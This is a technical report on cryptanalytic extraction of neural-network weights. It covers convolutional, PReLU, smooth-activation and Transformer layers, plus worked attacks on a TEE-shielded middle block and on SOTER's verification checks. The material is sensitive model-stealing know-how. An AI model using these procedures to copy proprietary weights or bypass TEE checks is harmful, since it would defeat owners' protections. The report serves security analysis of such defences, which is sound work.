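A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, over its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. Each position acts as a neuron that ignores everything outside its window. A kernel (2, −1, 3) fits over four inputs in two positions, so the layer's weight matrix has the rows

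(2, −1, 3, 0) and (0, 2, −1, 3).

Carlini and colleagues noted in 2020 that a convolution can always be written as multiplication by a matrix. A convolutional layer is therefore a fully connected layer in which most weights are zero and the others repeat.

Reusing each kernel at many positions helps the attacker. The first layer of LeNet-5, a classic digit-recognition network, has 4,704 neurons and 1,024 inputs. A fully connected layer of that size would have 4.8 million weights, but this one has only six kernels, each with 25 weights and one bias. A critical point at any position gives information about the kernel, and all positions of a kernel share one sign, so the layer has 64 possible sign combinations instead of 2⁴⁷⁰⁴.

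In deeper layers, the attacker can also merge partial signatures from different positions. Suppose a critical point at the first position gives (1, −0.5, –) and one at the second gives (–, 1, −3). Multiplying the second vector by −0.5 and merging the two gives (1, −0.5, 1.5), which is the kernel divided by 2. In an ordinary layer, these points would belong to different neurons. With several kernels, the attacker still needs enough shared entries to tell which points come from the same kernel.

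Recurrent networks reuse weights over time instead of space. Wei, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feedforward Networks*, choose inputs that make a recurrent ReLU network equivalent to a feedforward network whose depth doesn't depend on the sequence length. They extract networks with up to three recurrent layers, from raw outputs and from labels.

### Average and max pooling

Pooling replaces each small window of a layer's outputs with a single number. Average pooling is linear, so the attacker only has to multiply by another known matrix. Max pooling keeps the largest value, which hides critical points. If one position in a window outputs 5, another can switch on at zero without changing the result. In a 2×2 window, a critical point is visible only if the other three values are negative. If each were independently negative half the time, one critical point in eight would be visible.

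Max pooling also adds a new kind of bend where two positions tie for the largest value. With the kernel above, the two positions tie where

2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ = 2x₂ − x₃ + 3x₄.

Across this tie, the slope changes by a multiple of (2, −3, 4, −3), the difference between the two rows. The first entry is the first weight, 2. The second entry is the second weight minus the first, so the second weight is −1. The third entry is the third weight minus the second, so the third weight is 3. The bias cancels because both positions share it.

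*Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* uses ties between values in a pooling window to find the kernels, because ties are much more common than visible critical points. It needs only one visible critical point per kernel to find the bias and sign. The sign follows because the other values in the window must be negative at that point. On a modern version of LeNet-5, the attack recovered both convolutional layers and 93% of the weights in the first fully connected layer. The remaining weights belonged to neurons that never switched.

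*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* extends this to attacks that see only the network's output labels, by grouping dual points by kernel instead of by neuron. It also gives figures for an earlier label-only attack by Sun and colleagues on a LeNet-5 with average pooling.

| Pooling | Access | Layers recovered | Queries | Time | Largest weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
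| max | raw outputs | both convolutional | 164 million | 42 hours | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| max | labels | both convolutional | 2.1 billion | 13 hours | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| average | labels | second convolutional | 5.4 billion | 191 hours | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The times come from separate papers and probably from different machines, so the query counts are the better comparison. Hiding the outputs multiplied the number of queries by about 13 and did not protect the kernels.

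### Batch normalization and skip connections

During training, batch normalization rescales each neuron's value using the mean and spread of the current batch. At inference it uses stored constants, so it is just a multiplication and an addition. Suppose the first neuron of the running example, 3x₁ − x₂ + 1, has a stored mean of 2, a standard deviation of 2, a gain of 4 and a shift of 1. Its normalized value is

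4(3x₁ − x₂ + 1 − 2)/2 + 1 = 6x₁ − 2x₂ − 1.

This is an ordinary neuron, so the attacker can recover it like any other. They can't separate the gain from the weights, but they don't need to do so to make a working copy. In convolutional networks, all positions of a kernel normally share the same constants, so the layer keeps its shared weights.

A skip connection adds a layer's input to the output of a later layer. If the example network returned f(x) + x₁, its second differences would stay the same because the added term is linear, but the sign test would change. At (1, 4), a step of 0.01·(2, −1) and its opposite change the original output by 0.14 and 0. With the skip connection, the changes are 0.16 and −0.02, so neither side looks inactive. The attacker chose x₁, so they can subtract it to recover the original output. For this reason, Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis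 of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, treat access with and without the skip connection as equivalent.

Inside a deep network, the attacker adds the skip connection to the local linear map they calculate from the recovered layers. If no ReLU follows the addition, the connection can help the attacker, because it carries changes to the next layer even where every neuron in between is off. Fewer weights should then be missing from each signature. The attacker can't subtract the connection if it ends after layers they haven't recovered. The second difference still isolates the neuron in that case, but the extra path adds noise to the neuron wiggle.

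### PReLU: a slope on the negative side

PReLU, the parametric ReLU, passes positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a slope s, which each neuron learns in training. Leaky ReLU uses a fixed slope. At a critical point, the second difference becomes

S(Δ) = ε·c·(1 − s)·|a·Δ|.

The factor 1 − s is the same in every direction, so it cancels in the ratios between weights. If the first neuron of the example has slope s = 0.5, steps of 0.01 along x₁ and x₂ at (0, 1) give second differences of 0.03 and 0.01 instead of 0.06 and 0.02, and their ratio is still 3.

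Signs are harder to find for PReLU neurons than for ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron contributes nothing on one side of its switching point, so the attacker can look for that side, but a PReLU neuron contributes on both. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows that this rules out Carlini and colleagues' test and weakens the neuron wiggle. In wide layers, the weaker wiggle could leave too many wrong signs to correct by trial.

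Chen and colleagues recover the sign and the slope together. In one version, they compare the network's affine formulas on either side of a critical point. In the example, the output depends on the first neuron's value with a coefficient of 2 on the active side and 1 on the other. The ratio gives a slope of 1/2 if the recovered sign is right and 2 if it is wrong. Chen and colleagues assume that all slopes lie between 0 and 1, which rules out 2.

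Without this assumption, both answers are correct, because

PReLUₛ(z) = −s·PReLU₁⸝ₛ(−z).

A neuron with weights (3, −1) and slope 0.5 computes the same function as one with weights (−3, 1), slope 2 and a suitably changed output weight, so the attacker can choose either sign as long as the slope matches. In *Breaking Slope and Structure Restrictions*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this equivalence, which they call flip-and-scaling, to remove the limit on slopes in a label-only attack.

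PReLU also makes one step easier because it never sets a value to zero. Inactive neurons therefore no longer hide weights, and the local linear map usually keeps its rank if the layers don't widen. Chen and colleagues found that differential weight recovery fails when the layers widen a lot. Ma and colleagues developed a method that avoids this failure and tested it on several hundred widening networks.

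The 2025 experiments covered networks trained on MNIST and on random data. Each experiment used 64-bit arithmetic and ran on a single processor core. Probabilities for only the top few classes were enough for the attack. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) extended the attacks to leaky ReLU, HardTanh, ELU and step functions, using either raw outputs or labels.

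### Smooth activations

GELU and SiLU look like rounded ReLUs, and the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1. None of them has a sharp bend, so they "would prevent our attack", as Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2020. But in 2026 researchers used other methods to recover weights from networks with smooth activation functions.

Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, exploit the near-linearity of activation functions such as SiLU away from zero. The slope of SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is within 0.0005 of 0 at z = −10 and of 1 at z = 10. At −40 and 40 the difference is around 10⁻¹⁶, about the limit of 64-bit arithmetic. If one neuron crosses from one nearly linear region to the other while the rest stay in theirs, the gradient changes by a multiple of that neuron's weight vector, as with a ReLU. The attack combines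 these gradient comparisons with higher derivatives and covers GELU, SiLU, SELU and sigmoid networks. It can also identify an unknown activation function.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, write that the attack by Asselineau and colleagues needs high precision and may recover only some of the parameters. Their own attack works at much lower precision, but only in systems that compute on encrypted or secret-shared data using fixed-point numbers. In these systems, numbers that grow too large wrap around, so the output jumps even though the activation is smooth.

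#### Reading weights from curvature

Hasan and Vassilev don't look for borders at all. A smooth neuron curves the output over a range of inputs, and its contribution to the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) is a multiple of wwᵀ, where w is its weight vector. If the running example had a smooth activation, its Hessian at any input would be a mixture of two matrices:

| Neuron | Weights | Matrix wwᵀ |
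|---|---|---|
| First | (3, −1) | [9, −3; −3, 1] |
| Second | (1, 2) | [1, 2; 2, 4] |

If the attacker measures [10, −1; −1, 5] at one input and [11, 1; 1, 9] at another, they can look for linear combinations of the two with determinant zero, because every matrix wwᵀ has determinant zero. Up to scaling, the only two are the second matrix minus the first, which is [1, 2; 2, 4], and twice the first minus the second, which is [9, −3; −3, 1]. The rows of each result are multiples of one of the two weight vectors. In larger networks, the attacker fits all the weight vectors together by numerical optimization, which may not find the right solution.

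Hasan and Vassilev tested this on feed-forward layers with 64 inputs, taken from small vision Transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They needed 8,193 queries. The average cosine between recovered and true weight directions was 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU, or angles of about 20 to 23 degrees, which is far less precise than the results of the ReLU attacks. After they trained the remaining parameters, the copies still agreed with the original classifiers on more than 92% of predictions.

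Many language models use gated layers, which multiply a smooth activation of one weighted sum by a second weighted sum. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (2026) find candidate directions from the Hessian and then query each input x together with −x. They recover the sizes of the gate's weights from half the difference between the two outputs, which doesn't depend on the weights' signs. Half the sum of the outputs depends linearly on the signs, so they find the signs by solving a linear system.

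They tested layers from real language models. In high-precision tests on six Qwen layers, with all 1,024 inputs and 128 of the outputs, the median relative error was between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 9 × 10⁻⁶. In four tests with lower-precision arithmetic, it was 0.3% to 4.6%, and no test recovered every stored weight exactly.

In both attacks, the attacker must be able to feed any vector directly to the layer and read its numerical output, which an ordinary model API doesn't allow.

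They are also not critical-point methods, because they work at inputs where no neuron is switching, but they use the same measurement, since a second difference estimates curvature. With a ReLU, all the curvature lies on the critical hyperplane, so the attacker has to find that hyperplane before measuring it. The method of Asselineau and colleagues is closer to critical-point methods, because it still compares the two sides of a neuron's transition.

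### Attention and normalization computed from the input

RMSNorm, which many language models use, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. The gains can merge with the next layer's weights, but the division can't because it depends on the input. The division curves the network's output everywhere, but a ReLU neuron behind it still switches sharply. The attacker can tell the two effects apart by changing the step size, because halving the step halves the second difference from a sharp bend but quarters the one from smooth curvature. RMSNorm alone is therefore no reason to consider a ReLU layer safe.

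Attention combines vectors from different positions in a text, using weights that it calculates from those vectors. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) shows how to recover a single attention head, and proves that with several heads, different parameters can produce the same outputs. Even within one head, the query and key matrices affect the output only through their product, and different matrices can have the same product.

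Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, attack a complete block with several attention heads, two RMSNorm layers, two skip connections and a feed-forward network. The attacker chooses the vectors that enter the block and sees only its output for the last token. If this token is the zero vector, all attention scores are zero and every token gets the same weight, so attention reduces to an average followed by a fixed linear map. Zheng and colleagues recover this map first, then the feed-forward network, then the separate heads, and finally adjust all the parameters together to fit the block's outputs.

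The largest blocks had 788,224 parameters with a ReLU feed-forward network and 1,049,088 with a gated one. The attack used fewer than half as many queries as there were parameters, because each query returns a whole vector.

| Arithmetic of the attacked block | Largest relative output error |
|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 32-bit | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 0.11% |
| 16-bit (BF16) | 0.82% |

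Rounding a single number to BF16 can change it by 0.4%, so the last error is close to the limit of the format, and low-precision arithmetic did little to protect these blocks. But the blocks were synthetic and had no positional encoding, which gives a language model the order of the tokens. Zheng and colleagues also describe a November 2026 attack by Lin and colleagues that recovers several layers at once and handles positional encodings. It has worked only on small synthetic models, using 128-bit arithmetic and the final vectors for every token.

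## Applying the method to a shielded middle block

The owner of a device with a shielded block may have the same access to it as Zheng and colleagues had to their Transformer blocks. At best, an attacker can feed the block any vector and read its exact output. Deployed systems may restrict the inputs or round the values, but this best case shows how well shielding alone protects the hidden weights.

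### The block as a separate network

Suppose a model has 60 layers and a TEE runs layers 30 and 31. The attacker can feed vectors directly into layer 30 and read the output of layer 31. The attacker can therefore ignore the other 58 layers and treat the shielded block as a two-layer network whose inputs and outputs are internal values of the full model.

The main obstacle Liu and colleagues met in deep layers came from errors in the earlier layers they had recovered. This obstacle is absent for a shielded middle block, because the earlier layers are exposed and the attacker can also set the block's input directly.

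The difficulty therefore depends on the block's hidden depth, the number of ReLU layers whose outputs never leave the block.

| Layers in the block | Hidden depth | How the attacker recovers them |
|---|---|---|
| linear | 0 | one linear system |
| linear, ReLU | 0 | regression on positive outputs |
| linear, ReLU, linear | 1 | jumps in the slopes, then one linear system for the signs |
| linear, ReLU, linear, ReLU | 1 | the same, then regression on positive outputs |
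| two hidden ReLU layers | 2 | layer by layer, usually with full control of both |
| three or more hidden ReLU layers | 3 or more | the full procedure for deep networks |

If the block is one linear layer followed by a visible ReLU, the attacker doesn't need critical points. Whenever a neuron's output is positive, it equals w·u + b, where u is the block's input. If u has n coordinates, positive outputs at n + 1 affinely independent inputs are enough to solve for w and b. For example, the neuron ReLU(3u₁ − u₂ + 1) returns 1 at (0, 0), 4 at (1, 0) and 0.5 at (0, 0.5), which gives the bias 1 and the weights 3 and −1. The solution has the correct sign and scale, and the same queries can be used for every neuron in the layer. If each neuron is active on about half of the inputs, a little over 2n random queries should be enough.

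### One hidden layer: both sets of weights from one jump

Now let the block be a linear layer, a ReLU and another linear layer:

g(u) = C·ReLU(Au + b) + e.

Hidden neuron i has the incoming weights aᵢ, which are a row of A, and the outgoing weights cᵢ, which are a column of C. The block's slopes at u form its Jacobian J(u), a matrix with one row per output and one column per input. An active neuron contributes the matrix cᵢaᵢᵀ, in which each entry is an outgoing weight times an incoming one. An inactive neuron contributes nothing, so

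J(u) = the sum of cᵢaᵢᵀ over all active neurons.

When the input crosses one neuron's critical hyperplane, the Jacobian gains or loses only that neuron's term, the rank-one matrix cᵢaᵢᵀ. The rows of this matrix are multiples of the neuron's incoming weights, and its columns are multiples of the outgoing weights.

Abad and colleagues derive this jump for ReLU networks of any depth. In a deeper network, the jump's rows match a neuron's incoming weights only in the first hidden layer, and its columns match the neuron's outgoing weights only in the last. Elsewhere, they mix the weights of several layers. In a block with one hidden layer, that layer is both first and last, so a single critical point gives a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights.

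As an example, take the two hidden neurons used throughout, with weights (3, −1) and (1, 2) and biases 1 and −4. Let their outgoing weights be (2, 1) and (−1, 3), and let the output bias be zero. The first output is then the running example f, and the second is new.

| Input | Active hidden neurons | Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | both | [5, −4; 6, 5] |
| (0, 0) | first | [6, −2; 3, −1] |
| (0, 3) | second | [−1, −2; 3, 6] |
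| (−2, 0) | none | [0, 0; 0, 0] |

The first neuron has a critical point at (1, 4), where the second is active. The first and third rows of the table give the Jacobians on the two sides of this point, and their difference is [6, −2; 3, −1]. Its rows are multiples of (3, −1), and its columns are multiples of (2, 1). If the attacker scales the incoming weights to (1, −1/3), the outgoing weights become (6, 3), and the critical point gives a bias of 1/3. At the second neuron's critical point (2, 1), the difference is [−1, −2; 3, 6], which gives incoming weights (1, 2) and outgoing weights (−1, 3) in the same way.

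A Jacobian takes n + 1 queries for a block with n inputs, because each query returns all the outputs. With 784 inputs, the two Jacobians at a critical point take 1,570 queries. Abad and colleagues used exactly this number in tests on networks with one hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons. The single-output method of Carlini and colleagues took about 6,270 on the same networks. Neither count includes the search for the critical point. In 64-bit arithmetic, both methods recovered the directions of the incoming weights almost perfectly.

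### One linear system for all the signs

The jump doesn't show which side of the hyperplane is the active one. The attacker therefore gives each recovered weight vector an arbitrary sign. Let Mᵢ be the Jacobian on the side where the recovered vector gives a positive value, minus the Jacobian on the other side. If the sign is right, Mᵢ is cᵢaᵢᵀ, and if it is wrong, Mᵢ is −cᵢaᵢᵀ. With h hidden neurons, the Jacobian at any input away from the hyperplanes is then

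J(u) = t₁M₁ + t₂M₂ + … + tₕMₕ,

where every coefficient tᵢ is 0, 1 or −1. The attacker has measured J(u) and all the jumps, so only the coefficients are unknown. With m outputs and n inputs, there are mn equations. If the jumps are linearly independent, there is only one solution, and it determines every sign.

| Recovered neuron's value at u | Coefficient | The real neuron is | Recovered sign |
|---|---|---|---|
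| positive | 1 | active | right |
| positive | 0 | inactive | wrong |
| negative | 0 | inactive | right |
| negative | −1 | active | wrong |

Suppose the attacker has the right sign for the first neuron but has recovered the second as (−1, −2) with bias 4. Its jump is then [1, 2; −3, −6]. At (2, 2), the four entries of the Jacobian give

6t₁ + t₂ = 5,
−2t₁ + 2t₂ = −4,
3t₁ − 3t₂ = 6,
−t₁ − 6t₂ = 5.

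The only solution is t₁ = 1 and t₂ = −1, so the attacker has to flip the sign of the second neuron. The input (−2, 0) leads to the same conclusion, even though the Jacobian there is zero. Both coefficients are 0, so both neurons are inactive. The first recovered neuron has a negative value there, so its sign is right. The second has a value of 6, which would make it active, so its sign is wrong.

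The sign step needs no further queries, since the attacker can reuse any Jacobian measured next to a critical point. One more known output then gives the output bias e. The spare equations also act as a check, because the system will usually have no solution if the attacker has missed a neuron that is active at u.

This sign system was derived for this report and is not a published attack. Abad and colleagues leave sign recovery to earlier methods. The closest published methods work with a single output. Milli and colleagues also solve for unknowns that are −1, 0 or 1, but they use output values, and their method works only when the incoming weight vectors are linearly independent. Canales-Martínez and colleagues ignore any additional outputs in their system of equations.

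Using all the outputs matters in wide blocks. With one output, each jump is a list of n numbers, so at most n jumps can be independent. With m outputs, the limit is mn. Suppose the example had a third hidden neuron with incoming weights (4, 1) and outgoing weights (1, 1). In the first output alone, the jumps would be (6, −2), (−1, −2) and (4, 1), which are dependent because any three vectors in a plane are. But the three full jump matrices would be independent. For a block with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, using all the outputs raises the limit from 64 hidden neurons to 4,096.

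### When the signs don't matter

If the jumps are dependent, several combinations of signs may fit the same Jacobian. Any of them gives a correct copy. Two such copies bend in the same places by the same amounts, and their Jacobians agree at one input, so they agree everywhere. The copies can then differ only by a constant, which the output bias corrects. A small example is

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1.

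An attacker who only wants a working copy can skip the sign step. Because ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z, a wrong sign changes the block's function only by an affine map. The attacker can keep the wrong sign and add a direct linear connection from the block's input to its output. In the example, they could keep the second neuron as (−1, −2) with bias 4 and add −x₁ − 2x₂ + 4 to the first output and 3x₁ + 6x₂ − 12 to the second. They can find this correction by ordinary regression. The added connection also covers neurons that are on throughout the search region.

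Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, use such a term in an algorithm with a proven guarantee. They divide a random line into short intervals, measure the gradient in each, and turn the difference between each pair of gradients into a candidate neuron. They then run a regression on all the candidates, the inputs and a constant. For any network with one hidden layer and one output, the number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the size of the network, bounds on its weights and biases, and the accuracy required. An attacker could apply the algorithm to one output of the block at a time.

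The guarantee covers the average squared error on Gaussian inputs, so it doesn't promise to recover every weight. The function

ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − δ) − ReLU(2x − 2a − δ)

shows why. It is zero everywhere except for a small bump between a and a + δ, which a search by halving usually misses because the bends cancel out. To find the bump, the attacker has to try a number of points that grows in proportion to 1/δ. A secret block could contain such a bump, although nothing in ordinary training aims to produce one.

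### A ReLU at the output or a connection around the block

If the block ends in a ReLU, that ReLU hides any output whose value before it is negative, and the output's row in the Jacobian is zero. In the example, the outputs at (1, 4) are −5 and 15, so an output ReLU would hide the first. The first neuron's jump would change from [6, −2; 3, −1] to [0, 0; 3, −1]. The attacker could still recover the incoming weights (3, −1), but only one of the two outgoing weights.

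The attacker therefore needs only one visible output at a critical point to recover a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias. They find the signs with the same linear system, using only the positive outputs and the jumps whose entries for those outputs are known. Once they have recovered the hidden layer, they can calculate its values for any input. Each visible output is then a linear layer followed by a ReLU, so regression on its positive values gives the remaining weights.

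The output ReLUs also create bends, but these are easy to recognize. When an output switches, its value reaches zero and no other output bends, whereas a hidden neuron that switches usually bends several outputs at once. The attacker can use any input except those where all the outputs are zero.

If the skip connection is added outside the TEE, the attacker can already read the block's own output. If it is added inside, the attacker subtracts the known input from the output, which subtracts the identity matrix from the Jacobian. In the example with a skip connection, the Jacobian at (2, 2) is [6, −4; 6, 6], and subtracting the identity leaves [5, −4; 6, 5], as before. If a ReLU follows the addition, the subtraction works only for positive outputs.

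Some skip connections pass through a linear layer, whose weights the TEE may also hide. The signs of a block with one hidden layer are then impossible to determine, because flipping a neuron's sign and changing the linear layer to match gives exactly the same function. The attacker can choose any signs and fit the linear layer afterwards, so hiding its weights doesn't prevent a correct copy.

### Two hidden layers

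If the block has two hidden layers, the attacker recovers the first one in the same way as the first layer of any network. If that layer has no more neurons than the block has inputs, the attacker usually also has full control of the second layer near an input where every first-layer neuron is active.

The jumps also help sort the critical points by layer. For a neuron in the first hidden layer, the incoming weights repeat from one critical point to the next, while the columns of the jump change with the active neurons in the second layer. For a neuron in the second hidden layer, the columns repeat and the rows change. If both repeat, the two points probably lie in regions with the same active neurons, and the attacker needs another point to determine the layer.

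Abad and colleagues considered using repeated columns to work backwards from the output. An attacker who knows the columns of the output layer up to a factor can write Ch + e = g(u), where h holds the last hidden layer's values. The attacker could solve for h if the bias e were also known and the columns were independent. A negative value in h would reveal a column with the wrong sign, since a ReLU never outputs a negative value. But e is normally unknown, and Abad and colleagues leave recovery from both ends as an open problem.

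The first backward step may be easier for a shielded block, because its output can be as wide as its hidden layers, whereas a classifier may have only ten outputs. If the columns are independent, the attacker can solve the equations as though e were zero, which gives each hidden value up to a factor and a constant shift. When a ReLU neuron is often inactive, the same extreme value will recur among its recovered values. This value gives the shift, and the column's sign is right if the value is the minimum and wrong if it is the maximum.

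Suppose the example had an output bias of (7, 0). Solving 2y₁ − y₂ = g₁ and y₁ + 3y₂ = g₂ would give y₁ = h₁ + 3 and y₂ = h₂ − 1. Over many inputs, y₁ and y₂ would often equal their minimum values, 3 and −1. The attacker could subtract these values and read the hidden layer's outputs directly, which would reduce the block's hidden depth by one. This derivation is also the report's own, and it relies on exact outputs and on correctly identifying the columns of the last layer.

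### Three or more hidden layers

From the third hidden layer on, most of the difficulties of whole-network extraction return, including partial signatures, too few independent directions, false neurons from later layers and errors that build up across layers. Neurons in the middle layers have neither repeating rows nor repeating columns until the attacker has peeled off the layers before them. The sign system needs more unknowns because a neuron's effect on the output depends on which later neurons are active.

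Layer depth is counted from the block's input, so the third hidden layer of a block in the middle of a 60-layer model is roughly as hard to recover as the third hidden layer of a small network. A block of two or three layers would therefore be poorly protected if its designer relied on the model's overall depth.

A deeper block's width may protect it better than its position in the model does. The end-to-end attack by Liu and colleagues reached eight hidden layers only at width 8. However, their networks had one or ten outputs, and a block with hundreds of visible outputs gives more equations per query, so these results may underestimate what an attacker could recover.

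### SEEK: recovering layers by shifting their values

The closest published case is *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022), which attacks services that run a secret model on a client's encrypted data. The server computes the linear layers on encrypted numbers. For each ReLU, the client and server hold separate shares of every value, which add up to the true value. Neither can read the value from its own share, but the client can shift it by adding any number to its share, and the server won't notice. The client can do this before and after every ReLU, though it sees only the predicted class.

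The attack starts from a tie between two classes, where even a small change in the final outputs changes the label. The client then shifts one hidden value and checks whether the tie still holds.

Suppose a value before the ReLU is −3. Adding 2 has no effect, because the ReLU still returns 0, but adding more than 3 changes the output and breaks the tie. The largest shift that has no effect is 3, which gives the size of the hidden value. For a positive value such as 5, the client subtracts a number before the ReLU and adds it back afterwards. Subtracting 2 has no effect, since ReLU(5 − 2) + 2 = 5, but subtracting 6 breaks the tie, since ReLU(5 − 6) + 6 = 6. The largest number the client can subtract without breaking the tie is 5, the hidden value.

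The client can also control the next layer's inputs. A large negative shift sets all the ReLU outputs to zero, and a second shift then gives them any values the client wants. When all inputs are zero, the next layer's values are its biases. When only one input, x, is nonzero, each value is wx + b, which gives one weight per neuron. In a convolutional layer, the client can repeat the same measurement at many positions at once to improve accuracy.

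Chen and Fan tested the attack on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters. The attack took an average of 45.8 model calls per parameter, or about 536 million in total. The average relative error was 0.0007% for biases and 0.004% for weights. Errors tended to be larger in layers closer to the output, where a shift sometimes changed the scores of both tied classes almost equally, so the client missed it. Repeating the measurement from a different tie reduces this problem. The attack also handled max pooling and skip connections, including those with their own weights. It could recover the last layer only up to constants that affect every class equally, because these never change the label.

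An earlier attack by Lehmkuhl and colleagues used the same kind of shifts but needed the raw outputs. According to Chen and Fan, it took less than one call per parameter and worked on models up to ten layers deep. They report that shuffling a layer's values increases the work SEEK requires by only a constant factor, and that protocols designed for dishonest clients prevent the attack but add considerable computation and communication.

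SEEK is good evidence that the depth of the surrounding model need not matter, since the client can attack each layer separately and in any order. It doesn't test a block with hidden ReLU layers, because the client can shift values on both sides of every ReLU, which exposes each linear layer on its own.

| | Client in SEEK | Owner of a device with a shielded block |
|---|---|---|
| Reads values between layers | no, only the predicted class | yes, at the block's boundary |
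| Changes values between layers | yes, around every ReLU | only at the boundary, if the design allows it |
| ReLUs out of reach | none | those inside the block |
| Where the secret layers run | on the provider's server | on the owner's device |

The owner of the device can read boundary values directly, so they don't need SEEK's search for ties. But they may be unable to change those values, which SEEK requires. Some TEE designs also expose more than boundary values. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes systems in which the TEE disguises secret weights and sends them to an ordinary GPU for the heavy computation. The owner can observe the GPU's memory, so they can also read the disguised weights.

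## What deployed partitions let an attacker see and choose

Published designs usually limit an attacker's access to a shielded block by restricting the block's inputs, rounding the values that cross its boundary, or hiding those values.

### Inputs that the exposed layers can produce

Under observed-input access, the attacker chooses only the input of the whole model, and the exposed earlier layers turn it into the block's input u. The attacker knows these layers, so they can search for a model input that gives a particular u without querying the block. But some values of u may be unreachable.

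If the exposed layers end in a ReLU, no coordinate of u can be negative. In the running example, 2·ReLU(3u₁ − u₂ + 1) − ReLU(u₁ + 2u₂ − 4), this restricts the attacker to a quarter of the plane. The first neuron's critical point (0, 1) is on the edge of this region, and the attacker can't measure there because the step to (−0.01, 1) is impossible. They can use (1, 4) on the same line instead. The second neuron still switches at (2, 1), so the attacker can recover both neurons. However, a neuron such as ReLU(u₁ + u₂ + 1) would always be on, and the copy could only represent it as part of an affine map.

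The exposed layers may also confine u to fewer dimensions, which causes the same rank deficiency as in deep networks. Suppose they only ever produce vectors with u₁ = u₂ = s, where s is not negative. The first neuron is then always on, and the block computes

2(2s + 1) − ReLU(3s − 4).

The attacker finds a single bend at s = 4/3. The second neuron's weights could be (1, 2), (3, 0) or (1.5, 1.5), since only their sum affects the output. Similarly, if one coordinate of u is always zero, the attacker can't learn the weights that multiply it.

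A copy with the wrong weights (3, 0) still matches the original on every vector the exposed layers can produce, so together they give the right answer for every input a user could enter. An attacker can therefore use the copy to run the model without the TEE. But the copy may fail if the attacker retrains the earlier layers or moves the block into another model, because the block may then receive other vectors. At (0, 3), for example, the true second neuron outputs 2 and the copied one outputs 0.

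Language models restrict the attacker further. Their input is a sequence of discrete tokens, so the reachable values of u are separate points, and the attacker can't change u slightly. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attacks a cryptographic protocol that shows the client each layer's values in shuffled order. The attack needs pairs of nearly equal vectors to undo the shuffling. It can't get them by changing the input slightly, so it uses the small random errors that the protocol makes when it rounds. A TEE that computes deterministically makes no random errors that an attacker could use this way.

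### Who enforces the restriction

The exposed layers run on hardware that the attacker controls. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, assume that the device's owner can intercept and change everything that passes between the TEE and the GPU. The owner can then skip the exposed layers and send the block any vector. In a language model, this can be an internal vector that doesn't correspond to any text. The attacker is therefore limited to observed-input access only if the TEE checks the exposed layers' computation.

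*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) uses an algorithm by Freivalds to check the results of linear layers, which compute y = xW. The TEE chooses a secret random vector s and calculates Ws in advance. It then checks each result by comparing y·s with x·(Ws), which takes far less work than computing xW.

For example, let W have the rows (3, 1) and (−1, 2), and let s be (4, 7), so Ws is (19, 10). For x = (1, 2), the correct result is y = (1, 5), and both sides of the comparison are 39. If the owner returns (2, 5) instead, the left side is 43 and the TEE detects the change. For this check to enforce reachable inputs, the TEE has to apply it to every exposed linear layer and compute the non-linear steps between them itself.

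A design named SOTER uses a different kind of check, mixing test vectors with known answers into the real data. It builds all its test vectors from ten stored ones, so they lie in a ten-dimensional subspace. Saini and colleagues show that an attacker can find this subspace, answer the test vectors correctly and tamper with the other answers.

### What rounding does to a bend

At the running example's critical point (0, 1), a step of ε along u₁ gives a second difference of 6ε. Suppose the attacker can choose any input, but the block returns 8-bit outputs covering 0 to 6. Neighboring outputs are then 6/255 apart, or about 0.024. A step of 0.001 gives a second difference of 0.006, but the attacker doesn't see it because all three outputs round to zero.

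Rounding can shift the second difference by up to two gaps, which is 0.047 here. To measure the bend to within 1%, the attacker needs a second difference of 4.7, which requires a step of about 0.78.

The table compares this with floating-point formats, where the gap between adjacent values depends on their size. The comparison is for a bend of the same strength at outputs near 6.

| Output format | Gap between outputs | Largest error in the second difference | Step needed for 1% accuracy |
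|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, evenly spaced from 0 to 6 | 0.024 | 0.047 | 0.78 |
| 16-bit (BF16) | 0.031 | 0.063 | 1.0 |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 0.0039 | 0.0078 | 0.13 |
| 32-bit | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.000016 |

At this size, BF16 is coarser than the 8-bit format. Gaps between floating-point values shrink closer to zero, so the attacker should look for critical points where the outputs are small. These figures cover only output rounding. A block that also computes in low precision adds internal errors.

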